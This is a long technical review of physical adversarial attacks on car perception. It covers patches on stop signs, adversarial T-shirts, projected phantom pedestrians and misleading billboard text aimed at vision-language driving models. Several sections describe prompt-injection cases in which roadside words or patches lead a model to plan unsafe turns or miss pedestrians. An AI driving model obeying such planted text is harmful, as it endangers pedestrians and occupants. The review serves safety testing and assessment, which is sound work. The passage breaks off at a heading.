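Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it includes the sales of all five brands, although they tested only four, and treats one model as representative of everything its brand sells. By their sales figures, leaving out the untested brand would lower the share to between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was.

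The 6.67% average also understates the risk from an attacker who can choose the pattern. In the test, two of the six patterns hid stop signs from C2 every time, so someone could rent that model, try all six in private and keep those two. For the same reason, C2's manufacturer could not use the average in a safety case. Wang, Xie and colleagues informed all the manufacturers of the results.

### How three of the cars remember a sign

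To investigate why so many attacks failed, the team parked each car and displayed an unaltered sign for one or three seconds. They then hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the place where it had stood. C2, C3 and C4 behaved each time as if the sign were still there. The speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the spot, and C2 displayed the stop sign until it passed the spot. C1 did not retain the sign in any run.

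An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign within about three seconds, but the car kept it in memory longer, even when the sign had been in view for only one second. Wang, Xie and colleagues call this spatial memorization.

They turn its effect on attacks into two formulas. Let *d* be the distance from which the car can detect an untouched sign, *v* the car's speed and *t* the time it needs to store a sign. On its way to the sign, the car has

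m = d / (v·t)

chances to store it. Testers usually divide the approach into *n* stretches of equal length and measure the attack's success rate in each, f₁ to fₙ, so each stretch contains m/n of the chances. A hiding attack has to succeed at every chance. Multiplying the probabilities gives its success rate for the whole approach, SysHA:

SysHA = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

An appearing attack fails only if it fails at every chance, so its success rate, SysAA, is

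SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

Suppose the car has five chances to store a sign, and an attack succeeds at each independently with a probability of 50%. A hiding attack must work at all five, so it succeeds in 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, of approaches. An appearing attack needs to work only once, so it succeeds in 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. The usual average over frames would be 50% for both. If the two attacks have equal success rates at each chance, the appearing attack always does at least as well as the hiding attack.

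The order can reverse for real patterns. SIB has a hiding version and an appearing version. On the detector they were designed for, the hiding version worked in about three times as many frames as the appearing version, but its estimated success rate from the formulas was 45.1% of approaches, compared with 87.6% for the appearing version. On six other detectors, the estimates were 12.4% for the hiding version and 64.2% for the appearing version.

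For RP2 in the white-box setting, the average over distances is 56.8% and SysHA is 6.6%, but that 6.6% is an average of values that vary widely with the car's speed and storage time. By the formula, RP2 would hide the sign in about 20% of approaches at 35 mph if the car needed a full second to store it, but in only about 1% at 25 mph if it needed half a second. An assessor who knows a particular car's storage time should use the value for that time instead of the average.

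However, the 56.8% starting point is too high. The rates at each distance match those Wang, Luo and colleagues published in 2023 alongside results for an untouched sign. The detector, YOLOv2, found the untouched sign in 71% of frames at 10 to 15 metres, in 31% at 15 to 20 metres, and in none beyond that. It found the altered sign slightly more often at the first two distances, in 76% and 35% of frames. RP2 therefore hid the sign only within 10 metres. The detector's ordinary misses explain RP2's near-perfect success beyond 20 metres, which had looked dangerous for a car that has to brake early.

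Excluding the stretches beyond 20 metres lowers the average from 56.8% to 35%. SysHA hardly changes, because multiplying by a rate close to 100% makes almost no difference. Memory still lowers RP2's success rate, but by a factor of about five instead of nine.

### Whether memory explains the failed attacks

Wang, Xie and colleagues present memory as a potentially major reason the cars resisted the attacks, but their results support this only in part. If memory protected the cars, C1 should have been the easiest to fool, yet it resisted all six stop-sign attacks. Both successful attacks were against C2, which remembers signs.

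The explanation could still be right, because the two cars may differ in more than memory. C1's network may be insensitive to these patterns, and C1 may also have some memory. The shortest wait in the experiment was 20 seconds, so a car that stored a sign for 10 seconds would have appeared to have no memory of it, even though it would travel more than 100 metres in that time at 25 mph.

The all-or-nothing results are harder to reconcile with the formulas. For transferred attacks on six research detectors, Wang, Xie and colleagues calculate an average SysHA of about 12.6%, which they regard as similar to the 6.67% on the cars. But if every run had an independent 12.6% chance of success, many combinations would have given mixed results. The probability that none of the 30 would have done so in three runs is about 6 in a million. A simpler explanation is that a pattern either works against a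 particular car's network or does not, and that repeating the drive in the same light changes little.

The same kind of dependence also affects the formulas, which treat the stretches as independent. In the extreme case, success at one chance guarantees success at all of them, and the example with five chances at 50% gives 50% for both kinds of attack. With partial dependence, the true value would lie between 3.1% and 50% for hiding, and between 50% and 96.9% for appearing. SysHA and SysAA correctly show which attack memory favours, but they probably overstate the size of the effect.

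Another difficulty is that the team drove at only 5 mph, the speed limit on the car park roof. By the formula for *m*, a car that detects signs from 40 metres and needs one second to store them has about 18 chances to do so at 5 mph, but only 3 at 30 mph. An attack with an 80% probability of working at each chance would hide the sign in about 2% of approaches at 5 mph, but in 51% at 30 mph. If memory was the reason the attacks failed, the low test speed made the cars look safer than they would be on a road.

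Manufacturers may also tune detection differently for different signs, which could be why C2 was vulnerable for stop signs only. Wang, Xie and colleagues can rule out maps as the cause of the failures, because no map contained the signs they had just put up on a roof.

A tester could use the team's parking experiment to tell whether an attack fails because the pattern transfers poorly or because the car remembers the sign. The tester parks the car at a fixed distance, shows it the altered sign for one second, covers the sign, and then drives past. Repeating this at several distances shows where the car stores the sign and where the pattern prevents it. If the car stores the altered sign at every distance, the pattern does not transfer, and memory is not needed to explain the result. If the pattern prevents storage at most distances but not all, the attack fails because the car remembers the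 sign from the remaining distances. This test would work for C2, C3 and C4, and it would also provide rates from the car's own network to use in the formulas.

### A poster that appears as a sign

If memory makes appearing attacks easier, they should succeed on cars where hiding attacks mostly fail. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack, called DiffSign. It guides a text-to-image network to generate a picture that a sign detector classifies as a chosen sign, but without the word or number by which people would recognise that sign. One of the fake stop signs has a ghost on it. The researchers print the pictures as posters 60 cm square.

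The researchers tested two production cars from leading brands, which they do not name. They used a poster designed to register as a 5 km/h limit for one car and as a "Children Crossing" sign for the other. They drove each car past its poster ten times in each scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. After every pass, they moved the car away to clear its memory, as Wang, Xie and colleagues recommend. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of passes.

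The account of the car tests does not give the number of scenarios, the speed or the distance at which the cars detected the posters. One failure in 30 passes would give a success rate that rounds to 97%, and one in 40 would give 97.5%, so there may have been few passes. One failure in 30 independent passes would support a success rate of at least about 85% for those cars and conditions.

The tests also lacked a control, such as a poster with the real sign's outline and a random picture inside. Some DiffSign posters keep the shape and colours of the real sign and replace only the text. A sign detector might accept any poster with a red ring around a picture, and the control would show whether it does. If so, the consequences for the driver would be the same, but the failure would be more like mistaking a truck sticker or billboard for a sign in ordinary traffic than like being fooled by an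 adversarial example.

The 97% result is consistent with the prediction that appearing attacks are easier, but it is a weak test of that prediction. DiffSign was already very effective on single frames. Outdoors in sunlight, the speed-limit poster fooled YOLOv5, the detector Ma and colleagues had used to create it, in 97.7% of frames, and Faster R-CNN in 84%. An attack this strong would succeed on almost every approach, with or without memory. The cars, the signs and the method of making the patterns also differ from those in the hiding tests, and the two studies share two authors, so they are not fully independent. A better test would use a hiding pattern and an appearing pattern with similar success rates per frame, on the same car and the same day.

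A car's memory of signs would matter more for the stop-sign poster at night, when the poster's success rate per frame fell to 47.8%. Ma and colleagues calculate that the poster would still succeed on every approach by a car that remembers signs, but they report no stop-sign results from cars.

It is also unclear how noticeable the posters are. When Ma and colleagues surveyed 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. But only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life, so most people might find the poster odd even if they did not mistake it for a sign.

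### From a wrong output to a wrong manoeuvre

McAfee's test is the only one of these in which a production car changed its speed. The others recorded only a symbol or a data message. A car that obeyed a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision, but evidence about how a misread sign affects driving comes mainly from simulation.

Wang, Luo and colleagues simulated five pairs of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed for each pair. In these simulations, the car never ran a doctored stop sign. The attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames overall, but all of them were too weak just before the braking point.

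That result depends on how hard the car brakes. From 35 mph, a car needs about 20 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s², and about 36 metres at 3.4 m/s². The FTE attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in 12% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, but in 96% between 30 and 35 metres. With the gentler braking, the same pattern made the car run the sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. A carmaker that softens the braking for comfort could therefore make a harmless attack dangerous without changing the network.

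The team's redesigned version of FTE concentrates on the distances just before the braking point. It made the car run the stop sign in all ten trials at 35 mph with the harder braking, and in eight of ten at 30 mph. At 25 mph, the car needs to react only when it is close to the sign, where the pattern was weakest, and even an improved version succeeded in only one of ten trials.

The simulation method also partly explains why the original attacks caused no violations. The software deleted each detection at random, with the probability measured for that distance. If a detector finds a sign in 90% of frames and its misses are independent, the chance of six misses in a row, enough for Apollo's tracker to drop the sign, is about one in a million. Real misses cluster, so a tracker on a road would lose the sign more often than the simulated one did.

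Timing matters for false signs as well. Ma and colleagues simulated a car approaching a fake stop sign ten times for each attack. The car stopped every time for the DiffSign poster and never for the SIB poster, which the detector recognised only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision. SysAA would count a single late detection as a success, which is correct when testing whether a symbol appears on the dashboard but not when testing whether the car brakes. To predict braking, a tester has to exclude the parts of the approach where the car can no longer respond.

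In simulation, existing attacks caused more harm when aimed at pedestrian detection than at stop-sign detection. Wang, Luo and colleagues applied the same method to a printed T-shirt from earlier research that hides its wearer from a detector. The unmodified shirt led to a collision in an average of 47% of runs across three detectors and three speeds. Results for each combination of detector and speed ranged from no collisions to collisions in all ten runs. They give no collision rate for a pedestrian in a plain shirt, so the detectors may have missed the pedestrian in some of those runs even without the printed shirt.

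## Attacks on pedestrian detection: patches, clothing and projected figures

A car can store the location of a sign, but it has to keep detecting a pedestrian because the pedestrian moves. In this respect, pedestrians may be easier than signs to hide from a production car.

### People as targets

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) explain in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* why person detection is harder to attack than sign recognition. A stop sign is nearly always a red octagon at the side of a street, so an attacker can calculate exactly where a pattern will sit on it. People differ in size, clothing, skin colour and posture, look different from behind, and have no fixed spot for a pattern. Creases in clothing can also distort the pattern, and arms or other people can block it. An attacker can cover the whole face of a sign, but a print on the chest leaves the head and legs visible,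 and a detector may draw a box around either.

Viewing angle is a particular problem for attacks that use printed clothing. A pedestrian crossing the road is side-on to the car, so the camera sees a print on the chest or back almost edge-on, whereas a sign faces the approaching driver.

Thys and colleagues considered an intruder who benefits from going undetected. On a road, the person wearing the pattern is usually the one the car would hit, so few people have a motive to hide themselves. A more likely victim is someone who does not know what the print does, perhaps because another person made the garment. Someone might also wear such a print to avoid surveillance cameras without thinking about cars. A fraudster could try to stage a collision for compensation, but would risk serious injury. These scenarios are conjecture, but they suggest that an assessor should not dismiss hiding attacks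 just because pedestrians do not want to be hit.

An appearing attack can make a car brake for a pedestrian who isn't there, which endangers the car's occupants and the traffic behind it. The attacker can stay well away from the road, which makes the motive easier to imagine.

### From a held patch to a printed shirt

Thys and colleagues computed a patch of about 40 by 40 cm for a person to hold in front of the body. They used the same kind of search as the attacks on signs, but ran it on photographs of many different people and aimed to lower the detector's score for the presence of any object. When they instead lowered only the score for "person", the detector tended to detect another kind of object, and one of their patches resembled a teddy bear.

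"Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras" (Thys et al., 2019) tested patches designed to hide people from the YOLOv2 detector. With the best patch pasted onto test photographs, YOLOv2 found only 26% of the people it had found without it. With a patch of random noise, it still found 87%, so most of the loss came from the pattern and not from covering part of the body. A printed copy also seemed to work well in filmed tests when people held it in the right position, but the paper gives no success rate for these tests. The patch worked poorly against detectors of a very different design, such as Faster R-CNN.

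In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reported that a patch made by the same method and printed on a T-shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18% of frames. It failed mainly because cloth folds as the wearer moves. Xu and colleagues therefore filmed people in shirts printed with a checkerboard and tracked how its corners shifted from frame to frame. They then applied the same distortions to the adversarial pattern while optimizing it, so that the print would still work when creased.

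| Detector | Digital test | Printed shirt | Printed shirt, folds left out of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74% | 57% | 37% |
| Faster R-CNN | 61% | 47% | 26% |

Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful in a frame if the detector missed the person wearing the printed shirt but found a person in ordinary clothes. Outdoors, the shirt's success rate against YOLOv2 fell to 47%. The detectors date from 2015 to 2017, and the study set their confidence threshold at 0.7, which makes misses more likely than a lower threshold would.

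A miss rate of 57% per frame would be very dangerous if it lasted throughout an approach. A tracker like Apollo's, which needs four detections in a row, would fail to start a track within 13 frames about 80% of the time if the misses were independent. But the shirt worked well only within about 4 metres and 20 degrees of straight ahead, and a car at 50 km/h has to start reacting at about 21 metres. The shirt's success dropped sharply at 30 degrees, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not resolve the pattern clearly. Xu and colleagues shrank their video to 416 by 416 pixels, and a sharper camera would resolve the pattern from further away, so the 4-metre limit applies to their set-up and not to printed shirts in general.

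The patterns also transferred poorly between detectors. All three methods compared, including the older patch, had digital success rates of 10% to 13% on the detector they were not designed for. Because the rates were so similar, many of these successes may be people the detector would have missed anyway.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, covered whole garments with a texture so that part of the pattern faces the camera from any angle. They made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the printed cloth and report that these fooled person detectors. Testers should include this design because it suits a crossing pedestrian far better than a print on the chest.

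### P3A: a patch filmed from a moving car

In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at a laboratory of the Chinese carmaker Changan, present P3A, a method for designing patches specifically for driving images. Pedestrians are usually small in these images, and earlier patches lose much of their effect. P3A therefore adds wide borders to many of its training pictures, which makes the people in them relatively smaller.

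Cao and colleagues also argue that the usual measures make attacks look more dangerous than they are. If a patch makes the detector box only a pedestrian's upper body, or split the person into several boxes, average precision falls because no box matches the whole person, but a car would probably still brake. Their measure, the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR), counts an image as a success only if at least one person in it has no overlapping box.

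This definition of a hidden person is better, but it can also overstate the danger. If an image contains four pedestrians, each with a 5% chance of being missed, the chance that the detector misses at least one is about 19%. The missed person may also be far away or on the pavement. Random noise alone had a PASR between 16% and 23%, so a patch's PASR means little unless it is compared with that of noise.

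The next table gives average PASR over eight image sets, seven of them from driving. All the computed patches were found using YOLOv2, so the rows for other detectors measure how well the patches transfer.

| Detector tested | Random noise | Held patch of 2019 | T-shirt pattern | P3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 16% | 22% | 24% | 71% |
| YOLOv4 | 18% | 19% | 25% | 31% |
| YOLOv5 | 22% | 25% | 30% | 36% |
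| Faster R-CNN | 23% | 32% | 45% | 47% |
| SSD | 18% | 22% | 30% | 50% |

On these images, the older patterns did only slightly better than noise against YOLOv2, the detector they were made to fool. P3A was far stronger against YOLOv2, but its advantage over noise shrank to 13 or 14 percentage points on YOLOv4 and YOLOv5. The same patch scored between 38% and 45% on three more recent detectors, so newer networks are not immune, although Cao and colleagues give no noise figures for these three.

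For the road test, the team filmed at 30 frames a second with an iPhone 15 Pro inside a car driving at about 7 km/h towards a person, from 20 metres away until contact. The person stood still, facing the camera, with the patch printed on A4 paper on the chest. The team ran the detectors on the video, so the car did not respond to them. With blank paper in place of the patch, the detector found the person reliably, with confidence above 0.9. With the patch, YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast version of YOLOv4, missed the person for 69 consecutive frames, or 2.30 seconds. In the same set-up, the longest run of missed frames with the 2019 patch lasted 0.40 seconds.

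The gap began when the car was less than 4 metres away. Cao and colleagues say they concentrated on close range because attacks that succeed only from further away are unlikely to cause much danger. That is true for a slow-moving car but not at ordinary road speeds. At 7 km/h, a car that brakes firmly after a half-second delay needs little more than a metre to stop. It could still stop for a pedestrian 4 metres away, so failing to detect one at that distance could cause a collision. At 50 km/h, the car covers those 4 metres in 0.3 seconds and should have started braking long before. The result is therefore most relevant to a car that is parking, collecting a passenger or pulling away from a crossing.

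Even at low speed, the outcome depends heavily on the rest of the software. The car would have had about eight seconds to detect the person between 20 and 4 metres, and the longest gap in detection was 2.30 seconds, so the detector must have found the person several times. A cautious design would not drive into a space where a person stood a moment ago, but a tracker that drops an object after six missed detections would lose track of this person within 0.2 seconds at the phone's frame rate. Cao and colleagues describe the test as simple. It involved one motionless person in one pose, so it shows that a long gap can occur but not how often.

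### Does a patch transfer to a detector nobody has inspected?

Besides the patch they tested on SSD, Zhu and colleagues computed patches on other pairs of detectors, which gives two more tests in which the detector was not used to compute the patch.

| Detector left out of the search | Average precision, white patch | Average precision, computed patch |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 52.1% | 32.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 45.6% | 33.9% |
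| YOLOv5 | 53.8% | 28.2% |

The patch transferred in all three cases, with an extra loss of 12 to 26 points. A patch made with the earlier 2019 method on YOLOv5 alone already brought SSD down to 37.5%, so using two detectors and the other refinements lowered it by about 5 more points.

These results are weaker evidence about pedestrian detection than about detectors in general, because the scores average over all kinds of objects in general photographs. Average precision also has the weakness that Cao and colleagues describe. Zhu and colleagues put the patches on trucks in the driving simulator CARLA. They also photographed printed patches in real scenes, some with people, but report no success rates for the printed patches.

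None of these studies of patches and clothing tested a pattern against the pedestrian braking of a current production car, so they do not show whether one would defeat it. The sign tests on production cars suggest that most patterns would transfer poorly, but that one that does transfer could work every time.

A manufacturer could test whether adversarial clothing defeats its own car's pedestrian detection by adding a printed garment to its existing track tests with dummies. The dummy would need to cross the road as well as face the car, and to wear three versions of the garment: plain, printed with the computed pattern, and printed with the same colours in scrambled order. The scrambled print is a necessary control because unusual clothing can cause a failure by itself, as the IIHS tests with reflective strips suggest.

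### Two pedestrians who form one stop sign

Clothing can also make a car detect something that is not there. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and printed it on the shirts of simulated pedestrians. They ran all their tests in the CARLA simulator.

The flower on a single T-shirt was too small and never stopped the car at normal size, but the car did stop when the team enlarged the pedestrian until the flower was as big as a real stop sign. They therefore split the picture between two pedestrians, placed so that the halves lined up from the camera's view. The pair walked along the pavement towards a junction at about the speed of the car, which kept the picture in view for longer. The simulated car used Simlingo, a driving program that describes the scene in words and acts on the description. An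 attack counted as successful only if the car came to a complete stop and the program's output gave a stop sign as the reason.

The car stopped in 5 of 10 runs when the pair's shirts carried both halves of the pattern, in 3 of 10 when the shirts showed the flower without the hidden pattern, and in 1 of 10 when the pair wore ordinary shirts. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as that between 5 and 3 about 65% of the time, and one at least as large as that between 5 and 1 about 14% of the time. With only ten runs per condition, the experiment gives little evidence that the hidden pattern did more than the picture of a red flower.

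The evidence that movement matters is much stronger. Across all seven shirt combinations, the car stopped in 19 of 70 runs when the pair walked and in none of 70 when they stood still. The likely reason is that repeated detections of a stop sign slowed the car before it reached the junction. With only one pedestrian walking, the car did not stop in any of 30 runs.

Two features of the set-up made the attack easier. Simlingo reported stop signs at this junction an average of six times per run even with no sign and no pedestrians present, so it was already prone to false detections there. The simulated pedestrians also matched their pace to the car's exact speed, which real people would have to judge by eye.

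The shirts also made Simlingo report pedestrians less often, which is relevant to hiding attacks. It reported them 4.6 times per run on average when the pair wore ordinary shirts, 1.6 times when they wore the pattern and 0.9 times when they wore the plain flower. The pair stayed on the pavement, so the experiment does not show whether the car would have stopped for them on the road. *Driving into Danger*, a 2023 study by Tong Wang and colleagues, came closer to testing this in CARLA. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, a pattern on clothing made the car speed up and hit a pedestrian, but the pedestrian stood motionless in the middle of the road, facing the car.

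### Projected people and brief signs on billboards

Production systems have reacted to false pedestrians that contained no computed pattern. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) used "phantoms", flat pictures of real objects that are projected or shown on a screen. They tested the Tesla Model X with two generations of its computer, Hardware 2.5 and Hardware 3, and the Mobileye 630, an add-on driver-warning device.

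In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), researchers projected the figure of a pedestrian onto the road, and Tesla's Autopilot braked. They also inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for a fraction of a second, and Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. A Mobileye device issued false notifications about projected and displayed signs. The January 2020 version of the paper also lists steering into the oncoming lane among the reactions that such phantom images caused.

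Nassi and colleagues state that a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds, or about four frames at 30 frames a second, was enough to stop the Tesla. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) reports that an image had to appear for 420 milliseconds to fool the Tesla reliably, and for 125 milliseconds to fool the Mobileye. Both figures for the Tesla could be right if the shorter display worked only some of the time. A driver could easily miss such a display and not know why the car had stopped.

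Phantom attacks exploit a different weakness from adversarial patches. The detector correctly recognises a picture of a person, but the system fails to work out that it is only a picture. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network or rely on an attack transferring from another model, which probably helps explain why phantoms worked on production systems when most altered signs did not. Better training against adversarial patterns would not necessarily help, since the picture contains none.

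Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car brakes for an object that the camera detects even if radar and ultrasonic sensors do not. Waiting for a second sensor to agree, as SMIRK does, would filter out more phantoms but also miss more people. The danger of the cautious policy depends on the traffic behind the car and on whether a driver can react in time.

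The experiments show that these reactions were possible, but not how often they occur in current cars. Tesla began fitting Hardware 4, the successor to Hardware 3, in 2023, and software updates can change how a car responds even when its computer stays the same. To find out whether a car on sale today still brakes for a projected pedestrian, a tester has to repeat the experiment on a closed road and record the car's exact hardware and software versions.

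## Testing driving models that read signs as language

A conventional system first detects signs and people and then decides what to do, so a tester can inspect the bounding boxes it draws around them. A vision-language driving model does both steps in one large network of the kind used in chatbots. It may describe the scene, give reasons and recommend an action without producing any boxes. If it also outputs the car's path, researchers call it a vision-language-action model.

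### From image to path without a box

A language model works on tokens, which are small pieces of text converted into lists of numbers, and writes its answer one token at a time. In a vision-language model, a second network converts camera images into lists of numbers in a compatible format, and the language part processes them together with any written command. A road authority's sign and an advertisement both reach the model as pixels, with no label identifying who put them up.

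Some of these models only recommend an action, such as "brake". Others write down their reasoning and then produce a path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe the second kind as two draws from probability distributions:

reasoning ~ p(reasoning | images, recent motion, text input)

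path ~ p(path | reasoning, images, recent motion, text input)

AutoVLA, a research model, outputs the path as a series of tokens representing small movements. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models generate a one-sentence explanation, and a separate part of the model then generates the path. In both designs, the path depends directly on the images as well as on the reasoning, so the path can be wrong when the reasoning is right, and vice versa.

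Without bounding boxes or confidence scores, a tester cannot calculate a miss rate in the usual way. If the car slows before a crossing, the model may have responded to the pedestrian, a red light or the car ahead. If the car does not slow, the model may have missed the pedestrian, or described the pedestrian correctly but planned badly. The tester has to infer a miss by changing the scene, such as by removing the pedestrian and checking whether the car's path changes. This works only when the pedestrian is the only reason to brake.

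The studies below tested research models and general-purpose models, mostly in simulators or on photographs. None tested a system known to drive on public roads. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* that real-time limits restrict the use of such models for safety-critical control, and that driving systems increasingly use them for auxiliary tasks such as describing a scene. This is a general remark about the field, so an assessor still has to ask the manufacturer whether a language model's output can affect the steering or brakes of a particular car.

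### A billboard taken as an instruction

In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) edited a real street photograph so that a roadside billboard read "TURN RIGHT". The user told the model to drive ahead, but it planned a right turn. The model had recognised the words correctly, so it would have passed a test of sign reading alone.

This is one example and gives no failure rate. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) counted failures in a similar set-up, in which a general-purpose model answers questions about camera images and then chooses an action. The car was standing at a crosswalk with people on it, and the right answer was to brake. On images not used to design the signs, a misleading sign raised the share of unsafe answers from 2.1% to 81.9% with GPT-4o, and from 33.1% to 51.3% with InternVL2.5, a smaller open model.

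InternVL2.5 gave the unsafe answer a third of the time with no misleading sign in view. The stated margins of error on its rates with and without the sign are about 15 points each way and overlap, so the evidence that the sign made it worse is weak. The effect on GPT-4o is far too large to be explained by chance. Burbano and colleagues also put printed signs in front of a small robot vehicle and report attack success rates above 87% at best. Neither test involved a car in traffic.

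### Why the model cannot simply ignore text

A driver has to obey some text, so telling the model to disregard all text, or removing the text from the image, is not a safe remedy. In a second edited photograph from Chang and colleagues, the command was to drive forward and a sign read "Road Closed". This time the model planned to drive on. A model that ignored all text would make the same mistake at every temporary sign.

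The team measured this drawback in larger tests, which involved photo editing rather than driving. They ran 250 cases in which text in a picture gave either a misleading instruction or a legitimate notice, such as a copyright warning. With GPT-4o, misleading text shifted the plan in 7.8% of cases and legitimate notices did so in 55.9%. A filter that removed all embedded instructions and warnings reduced both figures to zero.

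A model can also look safe because it seldom responds to text of any kind. In a comparison of seven models, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text but only 3.7% of the legitimate notices, so a test that used only misleading text would have given it a perfect score.

A model told to obey only official signs must still decide which signs are official and which apply to the car. Chang and colleagues tried a version of this in which one model call lists the text, a second judges whether to follow it, and a third makes the plan. In the photo-editing test with GPT-4o, this lowered the figure for misleading text to 1.1% and raised the figure for legitimate notices to 99%. It also gave the right answer on both street photographs. Two photographs do not show that the method is reliable on the road, and a moving car may not have time for three calls in a row.

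### A patch that changes the description or the plan

An adversarial patch is a computed pattern that can mislead a driving model without containing readable words. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested such patches on three research models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario, the car approached a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crossed, and the patch filled the advertising panel of a bus shelter. With the patch in view, Dolphins produced fluent descriptions of a clear road that left out the pedestrian. In the other scenario, the car drove along a motorway at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a patch on a billboard was designed to produce advice to turn right, into the barrier.

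With a patch, the models gave the unsafe advice in 73.5% to 76.0% of sampled frames across both scenarios, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without one. The crosswalk results also include how often the description mentioned a pedestrian.

| Model | Unsafe advice, with patch | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
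| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

Under attack, the share of frames in which LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian and the share in which it gave unsafe advice add up to 116.6%. If both figures cover the same frames, the model must have done both in at least 16.6% of them. A tester who checked only the description would have passed those frames. However, the team found mentions by searching for words such as "pedestrian", which could also count a sentence saying that no pedestrian is present.

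The failures lasted an average of 6 to 8 consecutive sampled frames, or three to four seconds at half a second per sample. A rule that waits for several frames to agree would not have filtered them out. But Fernandez and colleagues report advice rather than collisions, so their results do not show how often a car that followed the advice would have hit the pedestrian, or whether a separate emergency brake would have stopped the car.

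### Patches made for another model

In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) made a patch for each of the same three models and tried it on the other two, with five approaches for each combination. The table gives the success rates at the crosswalk.

| Patch made for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
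|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Transferred patches worked in 58.3% to 72.1% of cases here and in 61.7% to 74.3% on the motorway. Both ranges are far above the 6.7% rate for production cars, where 2 of 30 combinations hid a sign.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. Five approaches give only 40 to 60 sampled frames, and frames from the same approach tend to fail together. OmniDrive's own patch at the crosswalk succeeded 84.4% of the time in this study and 71.8% in the later comparison, although the scenario appears to be the same. The control runs had no patch, so an ordinary advertisement in the same panel might produce part of the effect.

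The reason for the transfer is also uncertain. The team attributes it mainly to similar image-processing networks, which it says Dolphins and LeapVAD share. Its transfer scores fit this explanation, as they are highest from LeapVAD to Dolphins. But in both scenarios, the LeapVAD patch had a higher raw success rate on OmniDrive than on Dolphins, even though the team classes OmniDrive as different.

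Other patterns transfer poorly between models. Chang and colleagues added faint noise to whole images and misled a version of Qwen, the model they had designed the noise for, in up to 94% of photo-editing cases. The same kind of noise misled InternVL in at most 14% and GPT-4o in about 1%. Large visible patches may transfer better than faint noise, but a manufacturer cannot assume that either result holds for its own model.

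### Spelling errors in the command

Text, the third input in the two-step description, can cause failures even when the scene is unchanged. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) changed the spelling, capitalization or word order of the command given to Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 while keeping its meaning. Someone at the roadside could not normally make such changes, but faulty speech recognition might have a similar effect.

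The team first ran 195 recorded samples in open loop, where the model proposes a path but its proposals don't affect the images it sees next. They tried several corrupted versions of each command and counted a success if any version worked. The path became clearly worse in 33.6% of samples with Alpamayo 1 and 11.5% with Alpamayo 1.5.

They then ran 50 clips in closed loop in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator, where the model's path moves the car and so determines the next camera images. With one random corruption at each step, the car strayed further from the reference path than in the clean run in 72% of clips with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. These figures count larger deviations from the path, not crashes. They may be higher than in the earlier test because small errors can build up in closed loop, but the two tests also define success differently.

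Changes in Alpamayo 1's reasoning were a poor predictor of collisions. In open-loop tests, corrupted commands changed the overall meaning of its reasoning in 83.6% of samples, but the collision rate in those samples was slightly lower than with clean commands. In the samples where the path became worse, the collision rate rose by 5.8 percentage points to 15.6%.

Closed-loop attack results need to be compared with clean runs, meaning runs without an attack, because these models also fail when they are not attacked. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports that its model left the road in 12% of AlpaSim runs after its final training stage, and that both Alpamayo models did so more often. Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtract the deviation of the clean run, which removes much of this problem. Comparing two clean runs of the same clip would also show how often the difference exceeds their threshold by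 chance.

### Does the stated reason drive the car?

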